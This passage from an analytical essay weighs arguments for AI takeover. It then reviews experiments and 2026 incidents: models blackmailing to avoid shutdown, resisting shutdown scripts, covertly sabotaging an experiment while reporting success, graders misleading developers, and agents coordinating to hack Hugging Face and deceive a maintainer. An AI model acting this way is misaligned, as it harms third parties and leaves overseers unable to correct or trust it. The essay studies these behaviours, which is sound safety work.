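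Russell answered that designers get objectives wrong all the time. LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes, which nobody would do. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, and that Russell was not. Turner later complained, in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that the participants should have been debating how likely it is, given what we believe about an AI's goals and surroundings, that seeking power would be its best policy or that it would learn to seek power. LeCun and Zador give a good reason not to assume that AIs will want power for its own sake, but this doesn't settle how often AIs would want it as a means to other goals.

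### Companies

Grace takes the argument for AI catastrophe and replaces the AIs with corporations. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that captures everything people value, and a company that pursued only revenue might serve its customers well until it was strong enough to harm them. Companies also have far more resources than any individual. The argument then implies that companies will take control of the future from humans. Companies do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity.

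Grace anticipates the replies that companies consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and that companies perhaps aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. She argues that anyone who gives one of these replies has found a premise that the original argument left out. The first reply seems the strongest, because a company that planned to kill everyone would need the help of employees who had families and consciences and didn't want to die. That safeguard would disappear if AIs did all the work.

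Governments also restrain companies, and companies have behaved differently where no government was strong enough to restrain them. The East India Company, a trading business with its own army, ruled much of India until the British state took over in 1858. The comparison with companies is therefore evidence that outside control can work on powerful agents with imperfect goals, but not that such agents have no interest in conquest.

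LeCun and Russell disagreed about what to learn from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, so people can correct a bad objective when problems appear. Russell answered that Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. Both are right, but the software had no plans of its own and didn't try to stop anyone from changing its objective, whereas an AI that fitted the planning premise might.

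### Small forces and large empires

In 2020, Kokotajlo used European conquests to argue that AIs could take over without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo credits these men with somewhat better technology and more skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. He notes that they knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. He says he is not a historian and did not investigate the cases in detail.

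An Oxford University Press blog article (2021) calls it a myth that 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans took part as warriors, guides and translators. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final siege are about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, or at least 80 allies for every Spaniard. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war, in which people pursued their own political aims. The siege didn't give the Spaniards control of Mexico. Another Oxford University Press article describes 26 more years of campaigns, in which native allies still outnumbered them.

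Pizarro's case is more striking. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, describes how the Spaniards ambushed and captured the emperor Atahualpa with about 40,000 of his troops stationed nearby. But these Spaniards too then exploited local conflicts and found allies before they took the Inca capital.

Disease also helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy in the fall of the Aztec capital. One of Kokotajlo's critics thought disease was the main cause of both American conquests, since a society that has lost most of its people and leaders can hardly organise a defence. Kokotajlo replied that even after a 90% loss the defenders would have far outnumbered the invaders, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic.

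Afonso, however, wanted only ports. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the new ways of fighting that transformed war within Europe played little part in European expeditions overseas. According to StrategyPage's review of his later book, he found that Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas between about 1500 and 1800. In Africa and Asia, disease and strong local states mostly kept them to small coastal footholds. If we count Africa and Asia too, the American conquests look like exceptions.

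The conquests still give the opportunity premise some support. A small group of newcomers can end up ruling a large country if its inhabitants are divided and some of them think the newcomers will be useful. Kokotajlo suggests that, similarly, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers. Something comparable happened to the Spaniards' allies when Spain later broke its treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

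We can't learn anything about an AI's motives from this history, because the conquistadors set out to get rich and conquer. They also had a homeland that could send more ships. An escaped AI might have no such support, though it might be able to copy itself.

Grace doubts that intelligence alone would give an AI this kind of opportunity. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge and institutions that other people built. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. So an AI slightly cleverer than any person might achieve little unless people gave it money, rights or influence. Grace admits that AIs may be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at working together, in which case the comparison with a lone genius would understate the danger.

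### Bees, wolves and farm animals

People treat many animals far worse than they treat each other, and factory farming is the usual example. When a critic raised it, Barnett replied that animals don't share our laws or culture and can't make agreements with us. AIs can make agreements, which is a real difference, but so could Cortés's allies, and they were still betrayed.

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that predation is only one of several ways in which unequal species live together. Sometimes both species benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among them, and the wolves leave their young alone. Zoologists think the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, which may get protection from other predators in return. People could wipe out bees but look after them instead, because bees pollinate crops. In other cases the stronger species avoids the weaker one,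 as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or ignores it, as we mostly ignore plankton. Brennan-Marquez thinks AIs would probably treat us in one of these ways.

He answers the objection that a superintelligent AI would be a special case. Greater ability would make it easier to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so he sees no reason for extermination to become more likely.

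If a weaker species occupies something valuable, better technology can make exterminating it more attractive than avoiding it, even when the costs of both fall in proportion. Suppose a species lives on land worth 50 to us, exterminating it would cost 100, and working around it would cost 20. Extermination would leave us 50 worse off and avoidance only 20, so we avoid it. If better technology cuts both costs to a tenth, extermination leaves us 40 better off and avoidance 2 worse off, because the land is still worth 50. Cooperation also becomes less valuable if machines can replace the weaker side, as cheap mechanical pollinators might replace bees.

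Counting peaceful relationships doesn't help much either, because most species have never had anything that people badly wanted. Brennan-Marquez accepts that people have destroyed many rainforest species through indifference, and that an AI could do the same to us.

Kept animals may be numerous and well fed, but they live on their keeper's terms. A beekeeper decides where the hives go and how much honey to take. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might in a sense farm people, and that this need not be a catastrophe, since pet cats no longer have to search for food. Some people might live better that way, but like the people taxed in Thompson's model, they would already have lost control. The bee example is therefore evidence against extermination but doesn't count against takeover. The wolves and monkeys are a better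 model of living in peace without one ruling the other, but Brennan-Marquez notes that the difference in power between them is fairly small.

### What restrains people

People who live together peacefully are usually similar in strength. Even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few others together can overpower them. An AI with many copies and no need for rest might have no equal except another AI.

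People also depend on one another. A billionaire needs farmers, doctors and electricians. AIs still need people to build data centres and keep the power on, but robots could gradually take over that work.

Laws can protect the weak from the strong, as when a court rules against a large company, because enough other people are willing and able to enforce them. There might be nobody able to enforce them against very capable AIs.

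Finally, most people care at least a little about others, and this restrains them even when nobody is watching. LeCun and Zador are right that an AI needn't inherit the desire to dominate that evolution gave to some animals. But evolution also gave people much of their sympathy for one another, which is why Yudkowsky expects AIs to lack it by default. Developers would have to instil it, or hope the AI picked it up from human writing, which contains plenty of examples of both sympathy and domination.

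## Experiments: what AI models do when harm would serve a goal

Researchers can check which motives an AI has picked up by giving it a goal and a chance to serve that goal by doing harm. They then change one detail at a time, such as whether the AI is threatened with replacement, and compare how often it does harm. The models in these tests are far weaker than a superintelligence, and the companies and people in the scenarios are mostly invented. But the tests concern motives that training has produced, and theorems about random goals don't establish what those motives are.

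### Blackmail in invented companies

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts a scenario in which Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

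A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, a range that covers only the models that blackmailed most often: Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (96%), GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta (80%), and DeepSeek-R1 (79%). In other scenarios, the models could leak confidential files to a competitor or let an executive die, and most let the executive die in at least some runs. The models often did harm even when their instructions expressly prohibited it.

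The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either condition alone led some models to do harm. Without either, almost none did, so the models weren't simply malicious or confused.

The models may still have been playing along with an obvious test. To check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence, though not proof, that it wasn't just playing along, because the researchers didn't choose which runs the model would believe, and whatever made it suspicious in some runs may also have made it more careful.

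A better criticism is that the scenario presented the compromising secret alongside the threat and left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal. A 2025 study by Gomez, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, let ten models take their concerns to an independent channel. The blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2%. In terms of the earlier inequality, the channel raises B, the value of the best peaceful option. It might also lower p, the chance of success, by reminding the model that someone independent could be watching. Either way, we should expect such a fall if the no-better-alternative premise matters.

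### Survival or an unfinished task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

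Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The model is told to finish the problems, then faces a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so, and the instructions don't make clear which takes priority. The DeepMind team rebuilt the test, varied the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each version.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
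|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% includes only runs in which Gemini complied immediately. DeepMind counted everything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% of runs weren't necessarily all sabotage. In a third of the failures without a warning, Gemini's output raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It did so in 89% of the failures after a warning, which were fewer.

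With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs training in AI safety, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none with DeepMind's. (No resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with about 0.3%.)

Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well. A request to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 but left it at 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when Palisade put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction." DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and also found it less effective.

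A reader of the DeepMind post objected that ambiguity did not explain the models' behavior. The reader argued that the models had reasoned that being switched off would stop them from finishing, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and simply gave more weight to explicit orders when they had them. The reader also doubted that developers could keep writing an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow kind of convergence, because the model resisted for the sake of its current task and the results gave no reason to think that it had acquired a general tendency to protect itself.

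Palisade's researchers also think the models resist shutdown mainly to finish the task, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Russell's coffee robot would resist for the same reason, so the lack of a survival instinct is no objection to instrumental convergence. But the results count against the weak-inhibition premise, because a clear order stopped nearly all the models from resisting. Thorstad adds that nobody in the test would have been harmed, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model on one task.

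Models may favour their own survival in subtler ways when nobody orders a shutdown. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an organisation should replace its AI system, changing the model's role but keeping the test scores the same. In one example, the model recommended the upgrade when it was a neutral evaluator or the proposed replacement. When it was the existing system, it recommended against the upgrade, citing integration and compliance costs that nobody had mentioned.

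Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect those they care about. If the behaviour is robust, AIs would be less likely to report one another for plotting a group takeover.

### Whether the rates have fallen

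Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original tests, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from pre-training. The safety training after pre-training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour it taught didn't carry over well to a model working alone with tools.

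Anthropic tried several remedies on experimental models. Training a model on examples in which it declined to do harm, in situations very like the tests, cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much data. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Claude should have, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

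These results are good evidence that developers can strengthen an AI's inhibitions, and that some of what they teach carries over to situations unlike the training. It is harder to say how much of the improvement would survive outside a test. The unbroken run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic had earlier left full results from these scenarios out of that model's system card (the safety report released with it). According to the card, which the programmer Willison quotes, Haiku had remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

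Later models may recognise tests without remarking on it. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't mention the difference, according to its system card, which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. If the suppression worked fully, awareness of the test had been hiding some willingness to blackmail, but much less than Opus 4 had shown.

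The old scenarios now seldom reveal harmful behavior in models from other developers, too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage tests with models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to steal the files. In the blackmail test, they either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios, since a model may have learned how to respond to a famous test without becoming safer in other situations.

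Developers have therefore begun to rely on more than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining these tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misalignment remains "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, but he complains that such ratings still come down to "vibes" after all the data has been gathered.

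### Sabotage on principle

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures and found some in which the model objected to its work on moral grounds. In one fictional AI laboratory, the model worked on an experiment that it believed would remove an AI's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers overruled its objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it, so it had to act subtly. It set up the experiment to have no effect and reported success.

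This is fairly strong evidence for the planning premise. The model worked out how people would respond to open resistance, chose a plan they wouldn't notice, and carried it out. But in 12 of the 20 runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test. Among the other models, Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in only one of its 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs combined. Many of those ten interfered without permission, but they told the team. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid an intervention in these runs might still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

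Claude models did worse when the researchers asked them to grade another AI. The graders read records in which a Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs, and had to say whether that model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no". In one version, the grader learned that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse, and in another, that they would use a "yes" to do so.

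| Grader | Wrong when "no" would discourage refusals | Wrong when "yes" would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The records were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the effect the grader expected its answer to have. Stricter definitions greatly reduced the errors. Giving models the option to decline did too, but Opus 4.8 still answered wrongly in 16.7% of cases with that option. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but this is a poor basis for ranking the models because the researchers chose records involving values that Claude is known to defend.

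Here a model misleads its developers to influence what later models will be like. This somewhat supports the lasting-goals premise, since the benefit comes after the grader's task is over. It gives little support to the serious-misalignment premise, because many people would also want an AI to refuse to help with mass surveillance. As in Amodei's imagined cases, the conflict with people starts from a recognisable moral concern.

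Some models had the opposite fault and obeyed too readily. When the fictional founder of a failing company asked for help hiding a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models that complied were not seeking anything for themselves. Such a model would be more useful to a person trying to seize power than to an AI trying to seize it for itself.

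### Villains learned from narrow training

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then became hostile on subjects unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, it said things like AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what writing such code implies about the writer.

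Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025 with training closer to what developers do in practice. Its models learned to cheat on programming tasks, earning the reward without solving the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that they then sabotaged safety research and faked good behaviour. In 12% of runs of one test, a model tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. When the trainers told models that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated but mostly didn't become hostile elsewhere. This again suggests that a model learns what sort of character it is from what its actions imply about it.

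If the assistant is one of many characters a model can play, as in the persona selection model, that would help explain why narrow training can have such wide effects. Secretly writing dangerous code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after such training. They found a pattern, which they call a toxic persona feature, that controlled the hostility more than any other they identified. Training an affected model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore its alignment.

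*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four other models back to a million web documents. The best matches included stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

So the hostile models look much more like human villains than paperclip maximisers. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about blackmail, which it blamed on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But Vetter and colleagues also found that training a model on the villainous documents didn't reliably make it hostile, while training it on question-and-answer examples made from the same content did. Perhaps a model learns the character by reading about villains,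 but adopts it only after training on examples of an assistant behaving like one.

Two other findings complicate the picture of the model as a consistent villain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hostility is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helps to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. In models trained on insecure code, prompts for a variety of characters produced less varied internal activity than before. A model damaged in this way could sound like a villain without having settled harmful aims.

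These experiments support the serious-misalignment and weak-inhibition premises, because they show that a small fault in training can lead to contempt for people in general. They give less support to the claim that AI would take over. It is easier for a model to say that AIs should rule than to work towards it, and a model that behaves like a stock villain may be careless or theatrical in ways that expose it. Developers can also easily reverse the change if they notice it.

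### Consistent and random errors

A villain and a paperclip maximiser would both have to keep pursuing the same thing for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures have that kind of consistency. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the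 second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its errors. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer, since a model's errors were also more random when it happened to think for longer than usual about the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

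The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error falls from 13 to 3, but the random share rises from 31% to 67%. A takeover plan with many steps would be more likely to work after this change. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance. Hägele and colleagues point out that an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again, but it could still compare several drafts of a plan before acting.

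The tasks also had clear right answers, and the training gave models no obvious reason to aim at anything else. According to the paper, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, as happened with the cheating models in Anthropic's study. How random an agent looks also depends on whether we compare its actions or its results. Gemini's secret sabotage used different technical methods in different runs but had the same purpose each time, so its actions would look erratic even though its results would look consistent.

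The study therefore gives reason to doubt that 2025 models could have kept to a long, difficult plan, but much weaker reason to doubt that later models could.

### The experiments and the premises

The table shows how each group of experiments bears on five of the seven premises. "Support" and "doubt" apply only to the models tested. None of the experiments provide evidence about the other two premises, opportunity and catastrophic result, because no model had a chance to take over anything.

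| Experiment | Planning | Lasting goals | Serious misalignment | Weak inhibition | No better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 models | Support | Silent | Some support | Support | Support when cornered, doubt once models had an independent channel |
| The same tests, later Claude models | Silent | Silent | Some doubt | Doubt, weakened by test awareness | Silent |
| Shutdown tests | Some support | Silent | Silent | Doubt when orders are clear | Silent |
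| Secret sabotage and false grading, 2026 | Support | Some support | Silent | Support for some models | Some support, since refusing wouldn't have achieved the model's aim |
| Emergent misalignment and learned cheating | Some support | Silent | Support | Support | Silent |
| Consistent and random errors | Some doubt | Some doubt | Silent | Silent | Silent |

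## Incidents: what AI agents have done outside their permitted scope

Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability attacked real people and organisations. Nobody had planted a temptation to see what the agents would do, as researchers did in the blackmail experiments, so these incidents are better evidence of how agents behave in unscripted situations. But it is harder to tell what caused them, because nobody varied the conditions one at a time.

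### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in early July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent a small team to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did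 not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off that model's usual filters against hacking for the test.

OpenAI says in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly identified its models as the source two days later.

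### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass the test, and many of them had a task that they couldn't do in the permitted way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

In terms of the earlier inequality, these agents had a poor peaceful option. An agent would fail whether it gave up honestly or tried to cheat and didn't succeed, so it had little to lose by trying unless it objected to cheating.

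Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would examine their records and disqualify them if they had obtained a string in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other runs. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the strings.

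METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
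| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI emphasises the second reason, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The disagreement matters little for the case for takeover, since both organisations describe agents trying to get a passing score.

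The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are good evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful. So even a goal as small as passing one test can lead an agent to seek access that would help with many other goals. Seeking power over humanity is a much larger step, and Thorstad says the argument needs it.

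The agents cared less about their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances or end their runs. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Their willingness to volunteer is consistent with Bostrom's view of survival as a means to a goal, and it counts against the idea that these agents valued survival for its own sake.

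### Inhibitions with gaps

In the records that METR examined, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% joined in. Fortune (2026) had claimed a few weeks earlier that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but these records don't support that. A Hugging Face employee had told Fortune only that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

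A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

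These agents therefore had some inhibitions, which sometimes worked. Strangely, though, they objected to an unwanted email but not to the break-in they were carrying out. Carlsmith hopes that a list of inhibitions could close off most routes to takeover, and this case shows that such a list can leave a large gap.

In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting the others to a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on AIs to expose one another's plots, although nobody had offered these agents a reward or a channel for reporting.

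OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and earned the reward. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the internal model. This directly supports the worry that developers who reward success without checking the method will select for harmful methods, even if they don't intend to.

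### How well they worked together

A takeover by a group of AIs would require them to coordinate, and these agents coordinated without permission and with little preparation. According to METR, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents recruited volunteers, divided up the work, and developed rules for vetoing one another's plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

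The agents also made many mistakes: they overwrote each other's work and raised false alarms, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

Conditions were unusually favourable to cooperation. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they faced the same kind of obstacle, and a cheat that worked for one might work for the others. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit to the improvised board. None had to share the gains with an AI that had different goals. The incident is good evidence that copies of a model can coordinate on a shared task, but not that AIs with conflicting goals could form a lasting alliance.

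### Attacks on targets that looked simulated

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. We can't use this rate to estimate how often Claude would attack a real target it encountered, because many of the runs may never have brought a model into contact with one.

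Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the tests. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it didn't stop.
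- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

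In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was trying to solve the hacking challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But AISI isn't sure when, or whether, it understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

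### Faulty tests or a warning

Anthropic thinks its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned but calls the circumstances "rare and unexpected", citing the impossible tasks, the agents' persistence, and their messages to one another. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Willison (2026) says that in the UK case the institute itself "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters turned off.

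There are good reasons for this view. The developers and AISI had told the agents to hack something, removed the usual safeguards, and in some cases left the limits unclear. Anthropic's models also had fairly good reason to think their targets were simulated, because Anthropic had said so. As in the shutdown tests, clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm.

But a faulty set-up explains how the agents were able to exceed their permitted scope better than it explains why they did. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Errors in the instructions made some of AISI's agents think they couldn't succeed within the rules, but AISI found that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

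The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet when it found it couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through an internal system to reach them. OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's report.

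Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, 1,000 would do so. Reducing the rate to 0.05% still leaves 10, and any of them could share what it found with the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Her worry is reasonable if later agents have similar motives and are better at hiding what they do. OpenAI took 11 days to notice this group of agents, although they made little effort to hide from people.

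The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. That is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products, which some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI, which has no AI model to sell, also found similar behaviour.

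### How far this is from a takeover

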